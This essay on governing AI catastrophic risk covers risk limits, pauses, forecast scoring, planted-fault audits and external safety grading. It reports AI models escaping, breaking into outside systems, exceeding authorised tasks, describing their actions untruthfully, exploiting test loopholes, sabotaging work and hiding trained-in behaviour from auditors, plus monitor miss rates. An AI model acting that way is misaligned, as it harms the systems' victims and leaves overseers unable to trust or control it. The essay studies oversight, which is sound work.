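The published results don't supply the missing number either. In a test of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ten independent tries would have a 59% chance of getting past that layer of Astra's safeguards, though other layers might stop the attack. In another test, inspired by the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.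 If OpenAI ran a hundred such tests and saw no attacks, that would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. A risk limit would have required OpenAI to turn this evidence into a probability of severe harm and compare it with a ceiling. OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient might be correct, but it doesn't give outsiders a probability or a ceiling to compare.

### Pauses decided after incidents

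The Critical threshold did nothing to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development applies to models at that level, and the first it had placed there was Astra, which had no part in the incident. The rule therefore didn't cover the models that broke in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the escaped model had never been monitored.

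Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place. It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's concern to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The August slowdown was therefore a response to both a threshold and an accident.

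After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By 25 September it had also paused other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and using them with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to that escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

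These pauses required real sacrifice, and a sceptic about written limits could fairly argue that good judgement achieved more here than the framework had. But nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the pauses, and outsiders can't check now whether they were long enough. OpenAI chose the length of the first one and the conditions for ending both. Such a pause also depends on someone noticing the incident, so a developer that never looked for escapes would never have a reason to pause.

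A limit set in advance could apply to an event well short of a catastrophe, such as any agent reaching the open internet without permission. The developer would then have to stop similar tests until an outside reviewer agreed that it had fixed the cause. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop on 26 May, nearly seven weeks before the break-in. It would also have had to stop for some harmless escapes, and its staff would have had a motive to classify borderline cases as permitted.

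Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were now reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Even if the old thresholds were wrong, a developer that rewrites its limits just as its models reach them invites suspicion, which advance commitments were supposed to remove. OpenAI could address that suspicion by publishing how Astra would have fared under both versions.

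### European acceptance criteria and safety cases

The European Union has tried to make such limits harder to abandon. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to set criteria for accepting each severe risk. They must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether a tier is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin in case their tests are wrong. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not simply carry on, and may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or hold back its release. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding EU law behind the code.

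Under the code, each developer proposes its own tiers, so B could set lax ones and meet them. Unlike in a purely voluntary framework, though, a regulator can ask B to justify them. Williams and colleagues think European law leaves it unclear whether a developer may justify a risk by comparing itself with competitors. The code seems to allow this when a developer is deciding how well to protect a model from theft and comparable models with openly published weights already exist. It is less clear about other safeguards, and much will depend on how regulators read it.

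OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should come before training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in other hazardous industries have used safety cases for decades. Most AI thresholds apply to a finished or nearly finished model, when the developer has already spent the money and the model may have had the chance to escape. A safety case made before training would move the decision to an earlier point, when stopping costs less.

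A developer can't test a model before training it, so it would have to forecast what the model will be able to do. OpenAI recognized Astra's hacking ability only over a few days of testing in August. A convincing case would therefore have to rely less on the forecast than on the conditions of the training, such as how well the developer had isolated the computers, how often it would test the model during training, and which result would make it stop.

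## Testing a safety team's skill without a disaster

Risk limits and safety cases both depend on a safety team's estimates, so a board needs to know whether the team is good at making them. Scoring estimates against events works well for weather forecasts but badly for rare disasters. Suppose developer B's true risk of a catastrophe is 5% a year, and one analyst on its safety team says 5% while another says 0.1%. The board gives each analyst a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the analyst gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero.

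| Forecast | Score in a quiet year | Score in a year with a catastrophe | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.91 | −0.35 |
| 5% | −0.051 | −3.00 | −0.20 |

The analyst who says 0.1% gets the better score in 95 years out of 100, but only by 0.05 each time. When a catastrophe comes, she loses by 3.9, which cancels her lead from 78 quiet years. The other analyst has the better average, but the board would have to wait 14 years for an even chance of seeing him ahead.

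The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. An analyst who believes p and states q expects to score

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the board charged analysts the plain gap between forecast and outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and a quiet year as 0. An analyst who believed 5% would expect a penalty of 0.095 for saying so and only 0.05 for saying that a catastrophe was impossible. Squaring the gap gives the Brier score, which is proper but hardly punishes mistakes about small probabilities. On that score the two analysts would average 0.0499 and 0.0475, where lower is better, although one of them is wrong by a factor of fifty.

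A board that acts on a few years of scores can be misled even if the scoring rule is proper. If the board gave a bonus each year to the analyst with the better score, the analyst who said 0.1% would get it 95% of the time.

### What a bank can check in a year

Banks test their risk models with far more data. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Backtesting means counting how often the actual loss was larger. Under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count these exceptions over about 250 trading days, and an accurate model should produce two or three.

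Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone, where supervisors usually do nothing. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where it has to hold some extra capital unless it can show its model is sound. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where supervisors presume the model is faulty and raise the multiplier used to set the bank's capital from three to four. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off could catch most bad models without also catching many good ones.

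If supervisors acted on five exceptions, or days when losses exceed the model's estimate, they would wrongly suspect an accurate model 10.8% of the time. They would also miss 43.9% of models that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. Campbell's *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005) reports a result from Kupiec's study of this weakness, *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). If a bank passes off a loss it exceeds on 3% of days as one it exceeds on only 1%, a test using one year of data detects this 65% of the time, and a test using two years detects it about 90% of the time.

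An AI developer with one observation a year would need 250 years to supply as many. But its safety team could use the method on common events. For example, each day it could state a number of security alerts that it expects to be exceeded only 1% of the time. Campbell recommends also checking whether exceptions cluster, which in a bank suggests that the risk model adjusts too slowly to a changing market. In a safety team, a cluster just after the introduction of a new AI model might mean that the team was still relying on what it knew about the old one. The Basle Committee also wants banks to explain every exception, since a programming error and bad luck call for different responses. These checks don't test predictions of the worst losses, and a bank can predict its ordinary bad days well and still fail because of something its model left out.

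### Forecasts that resolve soon

Some steps on the way to a catastrophe happen often enough to score. In the earlier example of escaped models, the monitoring system had a 1 in 5 chance of missing an escape. A team can check that figure by staging 50 harmless escapes. If the system misses 20 instead of the expected 10, the team should double its estimate of the whole risk. The team can also run drills for the staff who would have to stop the model, but it can't safely test whether outside computers would withstand an attack.

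Other forecasts could cover whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within two weeks or a new model will pass a certain hacking test. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to collect that much evidence.

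Suppose a team gives each of 100 ordinary problems a 10% chance of happening within a year, and the board becomes suspicious if 16 or more happen. If the problems are independent, the board will become suspicious 4% of the time when the team's forecasts are right, and 87% of the time when the true chance of each problem is 20%. A year is therefore usually long enough to detect that a team has underestimated the chance of ordinary problems by half.

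The team shouldn't choose the questions, because it could fill the list with easy ones. Twenty questions about the same model may amount to only a few independent trials. Skill at predicting escapes may not extend to predicting terrorism, but the board has little reason to trust a team on the rare events if it does badly on the common ones.

### Two teams, one risk

A board can also have a second team estimate the same risk separately. If one team says 0.1% a year and the other says 5%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of seven or more, whatever the true risk is. The board learns this immediately and can ask both teams to explain their steps to find where they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because people with similar training who read the same test results can make the same mistake.

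In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) pay forecasters according to how closely they predict the median forecast of a separate group. If a forecaster expects the other group to study the question carefully and answer honestly, her best guess at its answer is her own best estimate of the truth. But forecasters would earn just as much by giving any answer that everyone expected everyone else to give, even if that answer was zero and nobody had studied the question. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong records, so that each forecaster expects at least some of the others to study the question.

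In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy and another for matching a panel of proven forecasters, while a control group could win only by lottery. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching the panel were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people rewarded for matching did slightly worse than people rewarded for accuracy.

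They also asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to estimate how many lives each of 13 American policies against Covid-19 would save. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Yet the forecasters as a group badly underestimated how many Americans would die in the epidemic. In August 2020 their median forecast was 280,000 deaths that year and about 110,000 in 2021. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and nearly 317,000 more had died by late September 2021.

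Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams solve this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but with five people it is 59%. Few employees of an AI developer may see its most worrying test results, and an evaluator who raised her estimate because of one could lose money if the other team hadn't seen it. The board would have to give both teams the same evidence first.

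In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose adding such scores to ordinary accuracy scores for forecasts about human extinction. Using them as a supplement seems right, because a group can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Planting faults for the team to find

An examiner who plants faults in a model knows what the safety team should find and can count how many it does. Anthropic tried this on a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

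He identified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by tossing a coin for each. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its overall summary and average scores obscured them because they also covered thousands of other conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

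The test was easy in one important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It also included only three faults. By the formula used earlier for clean years, finding all three is consistent with a method that misses up to 63% of faults.

A larger test gave worse results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 kinds of unwanted behaviour in each of 56 models, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times and could make ten guesses about the behaviour each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which had another AI write many varied prompts. A tool meant to push the models towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%.

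Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool found it more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from written descriptions. The tool hardly helped with models that had learned it from examples and then gone through the tougher training against confessing. An examiner could therefore make the same safety team look excellent or poor by choosing how to plant the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave every model a fault and told the investigator to find it, so their success rates don't include false alarms. An examiner needs to include clean models to catch a team that calls every model dangerous, since such a team would never miss a fault.

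Planted-fault tests give a board usable evidence much sooner than waiting for catastrophes does. If a test has 20 planted faults and a pass mark of 16, a team that finds 90% of faults on average will pass 96% of the time, and one that finds 60% will pass only 5% of the time. The main limitation is that examiners can plant only faults they have thought of. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Anthropic researchers, names two major difficulties with real audits: they take up researchers' time, and it is hard to establish whether they have caught everything.

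### What would have happened without the team

A team can be good at finding faults and still change nothing if engineers would have fixed the faults anyway or managers ignore the findings. To measure the team's contribution, a board has to compare what the developer released with what it would have released without the team.

The simplest way to test a safety team's skill without a disaster is to keep a dated copy of the release plan from before the safety review. Suppose the plan carried an estimated 0.4% risk of killing ten thousand people, and the developer added safeguards after the review that cut the risk to 0.1%. The change saves 30 lives on average. If the engineers had already planned half of the improvement, the team should get credit for 15.

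This method misses earlier influence. Engineers who expect a strict review may fix a model before anyone writes a plan, and a team that builds a good monitoring tool may make every later release a little safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that it is simplistic to demand a direct link between each piece of safety work and a reduction in risk, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. This is right, but a board that accepted claims of indirect influence without evidence could never conclude that a team was useless. The board could ask engineers, without the safety team in the room, what specific things they had done differently because of the team.

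The number of vetoes is a poor measure of a safety team's skill, even though vetoes are easy to see. A team that helps engineers from the start may never need one, while a team that sees each model only a week before launch might block three in a year because it was too late to repair them. A bonus for vetoes would favour the second team and reward it even for blocking harmless models, since nobody finds out what a blocked model would have done. A bonus for each flaw found would encourage staff to report one flaw as ten, and would pay most at the developer with the worst models. The board could instead have outsiders re-examine the blocked models and a random sample of the approved ones.

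### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always describe its actions truthfully. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

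Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to choose between that persistence and keeping the model within the limits of its authority. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

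This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a serious fault before release, and that the company will sometimes act on one even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

It is harder to say how much credit the safety team deserves. By 25 September OpenAI had already paused tool use by its most capable models, after a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra escaped on 20 September. After the summer's incidents and lawmakers' questions about them, executives might have held back Astra, which was meant to do complex work with little supervision, even if the safety team had been weaker. A board could check this by finding out what executives intended to do before they saw the test results.

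To judge the team, a board would also need to know how high the bar was, when the team had set it, and how narrowly earlier models had cleared it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and the decision to stop its successor is no evidence that approving Astra was right. Shelving a model also does not remove the risk of using it inside the company, where the July break-in began.

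The faults described in the press accounts concern obedience and honesty, and OpenAI gave no probability that they would lead to a catastrophe. The decision may have prevented a disaster or only a large number of annoying errors.

### Who can overrule the team

Someone has to be able to overrule a safety team, because otherwise it could block every release at no cost to itself. If the executive in charge of a launch can do so alone, the team's veto is only advice. Safety engineers use the term "separation of duties" for arrangements in which, as Hendrycks and Mazeika put it, nobody can "solely control or misuse the system". For a release, that could mean that only the board can overrule the team, and only with written reasons. The team also needs enough staff and computing power to test models itself, and it can hardly be independent if the executive whose launch it is judging can dismiss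 its head. (How the developer pays its members matters too, as discussed earlier.)

An executive who overrules the team should have to state his own risk estimate. Suppose the team estimates a release's risk at 0.7%, above the board's 0.5% limit, and the executive estimates 0.3% and launches. A year without a disaster wouldn't show who was right. But the estimates probably differ because of a particular assumption, such as how often the monitoring system misses an attack, and a drill could settle that within days. The board can then hold the executive responsible before anyone is hurt if he was wrong, and the team should lose some credibility if it was wrong, even though nobody followed its advice.

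The team's share of the blame for a bad release depends on its powers. Expressing doubts doesn't excuse a team that could have vetoed the release. If a team can only advise, its warning has to be accurate, clear, and early enough to act on. Managers who hid test results from the team should answer for its mistaken estimate.

In an emergency, staff on duty should be able to stop a training run without asking anyone, because an unnecessary stop wastes only time and computing power. In the escape of 20 September, the run continued for hours after the first alert.

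### A review of an invented team

Developer D's safety team estimates that the company ran a 0.9% risk of catastrophe during the year. D released four models. At the end of the year its board has these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 short-term forecasts of trouble, each at 10% | 17 of the events happened |
| Second team's estimate of the year's risk | 3.6% |
| Safety team's prediction of the second team's estimate | 2% |
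| Planted faults | Team found 14 of 20 and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models |
| Release plans before and after review | Team changed one of four; chief executive overruled it on another |

If the team's 10% forecasts had been right, there would have been only about a 2% chance of 17 or more of the events happening. The team is evidently too optimistic about ordinary trouble. This gives the board a reason to lean towards the second team, though it doesn't prove that the safety team's estimate of catastrophe is too low. The safety team also expected careful outsiders to estimate 2%, more than twice its own figure. Its members may have had good grounds to disagree, or they may have reported a number they thought management would like, so the board asks each of them separately.

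Finding 14 of 20 faults is a middling result, consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. It is more useful to know that five of the six missed faults appeared only when a model worked on a task for many hours, and that the team had run few tests that long. The board gives the team the computing power to run more of them.

Dated records show that the engineers had already planned half of the improvement in the release that the team changed, so the board credits the team with the other half.

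The chief executive launched the remaining model when the team estimated the risk at 0.6% and he estimated it at 0.2%. The team expected the monitoring system to miss 30% of attacks, while he expected it to miss 10%. The board orders 100 staged attacks, and the system misses 27. The board then restricts the model until engineers repair the monitoring, holds the chief executive responsible for the launch, and takes away his power to overrule the team alone. It gives nobody credit for a year without a catastrophe, because that had at least a 96% chance of happening on either team's estimate.

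## How outside bodies grade AI developers

Outsiders who grade real developers usually can't order staged attacks or read dated release plans, as Developer D's board could, so they work from what the companies publish or agree to tell them. The most detailed public grades come from two nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wide range of safety work. SaferAI, whose staff helped write the risk-budget framework described earlier, grades only the text of the companies' safety frameworks.

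### The Future of Life Institute's index

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used public documents, press reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six domains, with 37 indicators in total. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator in them. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

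Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Letter grades can make a small change in score look large. OpenAI received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Its score has since fallen by only 0.03, but that was enough to put it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+.

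The domain most directly concerned with catastrophe is existential safety, which covers how well companies have prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F. The institute writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the grades sound better than they were, since the highest was a D+. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, and credited them mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

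Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero for it, the company would have lost at most 0.28 points, kept its C+ and still come first. The existential safety grade is therefore more useful than the overall score to readers who care about tail risk, though it doesn't distinguish Meta from Mistral, which both got an F.

### Outcomes, practices and promises

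An indicator can measure what a company's models have done, what the company itself does, or what it says it will do. The table sorts the 37 indicators this way and gives the domain grades of the top three companies.

| Domain | Outcomes | Practices | Promises | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 5 | 4 | 0 | B- | C | C |
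| Safety frameworks | 0 | 0 | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 0 | 3 | 1 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 0 | 2 | 2 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 0 | 7 | 3 | B+ | B- | B- |

Some indicators could fit in more than one column. For instance, the indicator on reporting serious incidents covers both a company's commitments and its record, and the table lists it under practices. If every indicator had equal weight within its domain, outcomes would make up about 9% of the overall score, practices 57% and promises 34%.

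Four of the five outcome indicators are benchmark scores, such as Stanford's tests of how well a model resists harmful requests. Only the fifth, on major safety incidents, covers real-world events, and its score depends partly on how the company responded. Giving outcomes so little weight is reasonable when the most important one, a catastrophe, hasn't happened.

The practices are more informative. For example, the reviewers found that no company had tested the flagship models under review in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. They also found almost no independent review of companies' own safety tests.

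But most of the evidence about practices comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the reviewers couldn't grade it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays a December report that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best overall grades, at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

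Companies can meet some indicators with little effort. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and xAI failed to answer it for the first time since the first edition. xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 between the two latest editions. With equal weights, that indicator can change the overall score by at most 0.07, so the missing survey directly explains little of the fall, though it also left the reviewers with less evidence on everything else.

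Mistral, which came last and didn't answer the survey either, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models for anyone to download and modify, so it can't monitor most users or withdraw a model. That is a good reason to use some different indicators, but the same limits would make a dangerous model harder to contain.

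### SaferAI's marks for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording lost marks, so a company that said it "may consider" a precaution scored lower than one that promised to take it.

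Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The weakest areas were identifying risks, with a median score of 16%, and analysing and evaluating them, with 17%. In the second area, combining the best existing provisions would have earned only 39%. No company scored above 10% for stating its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet. The median score for plans to keep control of a misaligned model was 6%. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive whose main job is risk.

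The marks are low partly because Stelling and colleagues held a young industry to the standards of industries with decades of practice. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's scores for themselves.

A developer with a good framework may still not follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Precise promises also carry a legal risk, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer the vague wording that SaferAI marks down.

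### Whether the raters agree

Both organisations put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman has stopped updating, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's, and that the institute and AI Lab Watch also counted things such as safety research.

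Agreement among the raters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use some of the same material. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Its reviewers still do their own scoring.

It is also hard to tell how much individual graders agree. The institute keeps its reviewers' separate grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth. Two more then checked the results until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent but doesn't show how much two people scoring the same area separately would have differed.

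The top three companies in the index kept the same order from winter to summer. Most of the reviewers were the same people, though, so this is better evidence that the reviewers are consistent than that they are right. An overall score can also stay nearly the same while the grades behind it change. Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01, while its risk assessment grade fell from a B to a C+ and its current harms grade rose from a C+ to a B-.

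The domain weights hardly affect the order at the top of the index. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, OpenAI's grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's in all six. The weights matter more lower down, where dropping the current harms domain would move xAI from seventh to fifth, based on the published letter grades.

Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's ratings is more fragile. It leads OpenAI by one point because it scored 49% for governance and OpenAI scored 35%. Governance counts for 25% of the total. If it counted for less than about 19%, with the rest shared equally among the other categories, OpenAI would come first. Someone who thinks that a named risk officer matters less than a clear account of the risks would have good reason to give governance that lower weight.

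Tests of models' behaviour are another way to check the rankings. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker of such tests in December, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One set of tests measured how often models exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

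In another set of tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. Two larger Google models did best. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Google DeepMind could therefore rank near the top or the bottom, depending on the model and the test. The loophole results do fit the index's low grade for xAI.

### The incidents that came after

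The institute published its index on 7 July, the day Axios reported on it. Four days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. In the following months, the index's four highest-ranked companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all disclosed that their models had breached outside systems. More incidents followed in the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police.

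If the four companies involved had been drawn at random from the nine, the chance of their being the top four would have been 1 in 126. High grades and disclosed incidents are evidently connected, but the reason need not be a fault in the grades. These companies build very capable agents, and they probably also test, search and disclose more than the others, which raises the number of incidents they report. Information sharing is one of the index's six domains, so the same openness that adds to a company's reported incidents also raises its grade.

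This pattern could have appeared whether the index was sound or worthless. To find out which, researchers would need counts of escapes adjusted for testing and monitoring. Nobody has published these, and even with them, nine companies would be too few for much of a comparison.

The incidents are more useful for checking particular judgments. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but they also noticed that OpenAI had told the institute outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. The July break-in then happened during an internal test, so the written comment was a better warning than the grade. One success doesn't prove much, since the institute made about two dozen recommendations and some were likely to resemble whatever went wrong next.

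The graders' best defence is that they judge preparation, and a company can be better prepared than its rivals and still have an accident. The institute describes existential safety as "preparedness for managing extreme risks from future AI systems". The reviewers also never called the leading companies safe. They gave the best of them a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, so a serious incident there would not be very surprising.

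This is fair, but a grade for preparation should still predict something, or no event could show that it was wrong. Better-prepared companies ought to be quicker to notice an escape, stop it and warn the victims. OpenAI's eight-week delay over the July break-in would count against the company, but there is no comparable figure for DeepSeek or Mistral. The institute could choose such measures now, record which companies it expects to do well on them, and publish a comparison of its predictions with the results in a later edition.

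### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI staff first noticed the company's agents misbehaving about eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI didn't publish this until August, so the seven reviewers couldn't have known, though someone with access to the company's internal alerts could have.

In September Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, which had studied the July break-in, had started work with access much like an employee's. Anthropic also works with other evaluators on narrower terms.

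| Evaluator at Anthropic | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit | Risks, incidents and practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
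| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model tests, simulated attacks, and whether models behave as intended | More limited rights than METR's |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are stronger than any SaferAI had found in writing. All 12 companies in its study scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

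NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish when the terms were negotiated, because they were worried about trade secrets. Some of that worry is legitimate, but to judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they have other significant business with. Anthropic itself says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it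 could still lose a valuable partner over a critical report.

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides good evidence that such arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the money may explain only part of the improvement. The risk an AI developer poses is also much harder to recheck than a factory's emissions.

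Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity firm, thinks METR's team is too small. He says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Krell objects that banks get whole teams of inspectors.

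A panel of six evaluators can't read everything, but it can learn a lot from a sample that the developer doesn't choose. Suppose a developer makes 200 important safety decisions in a year and handles five of them badly. Evaluators who examine 40 decisions at random have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the developer picks the 40, the chance could be close to zero.

OpenAI moved more slowly, signing agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements didn't provide the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. The institute's reviewers had noted in the summer that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offered to pay their outside testers, which limited the testers' independence.

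By early December, METR had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's agreements were less than three weeks old. That is too little time to judge either arrangement. A useful early sign would be an outside body publishing a finding that the company disliked and keeping its access.

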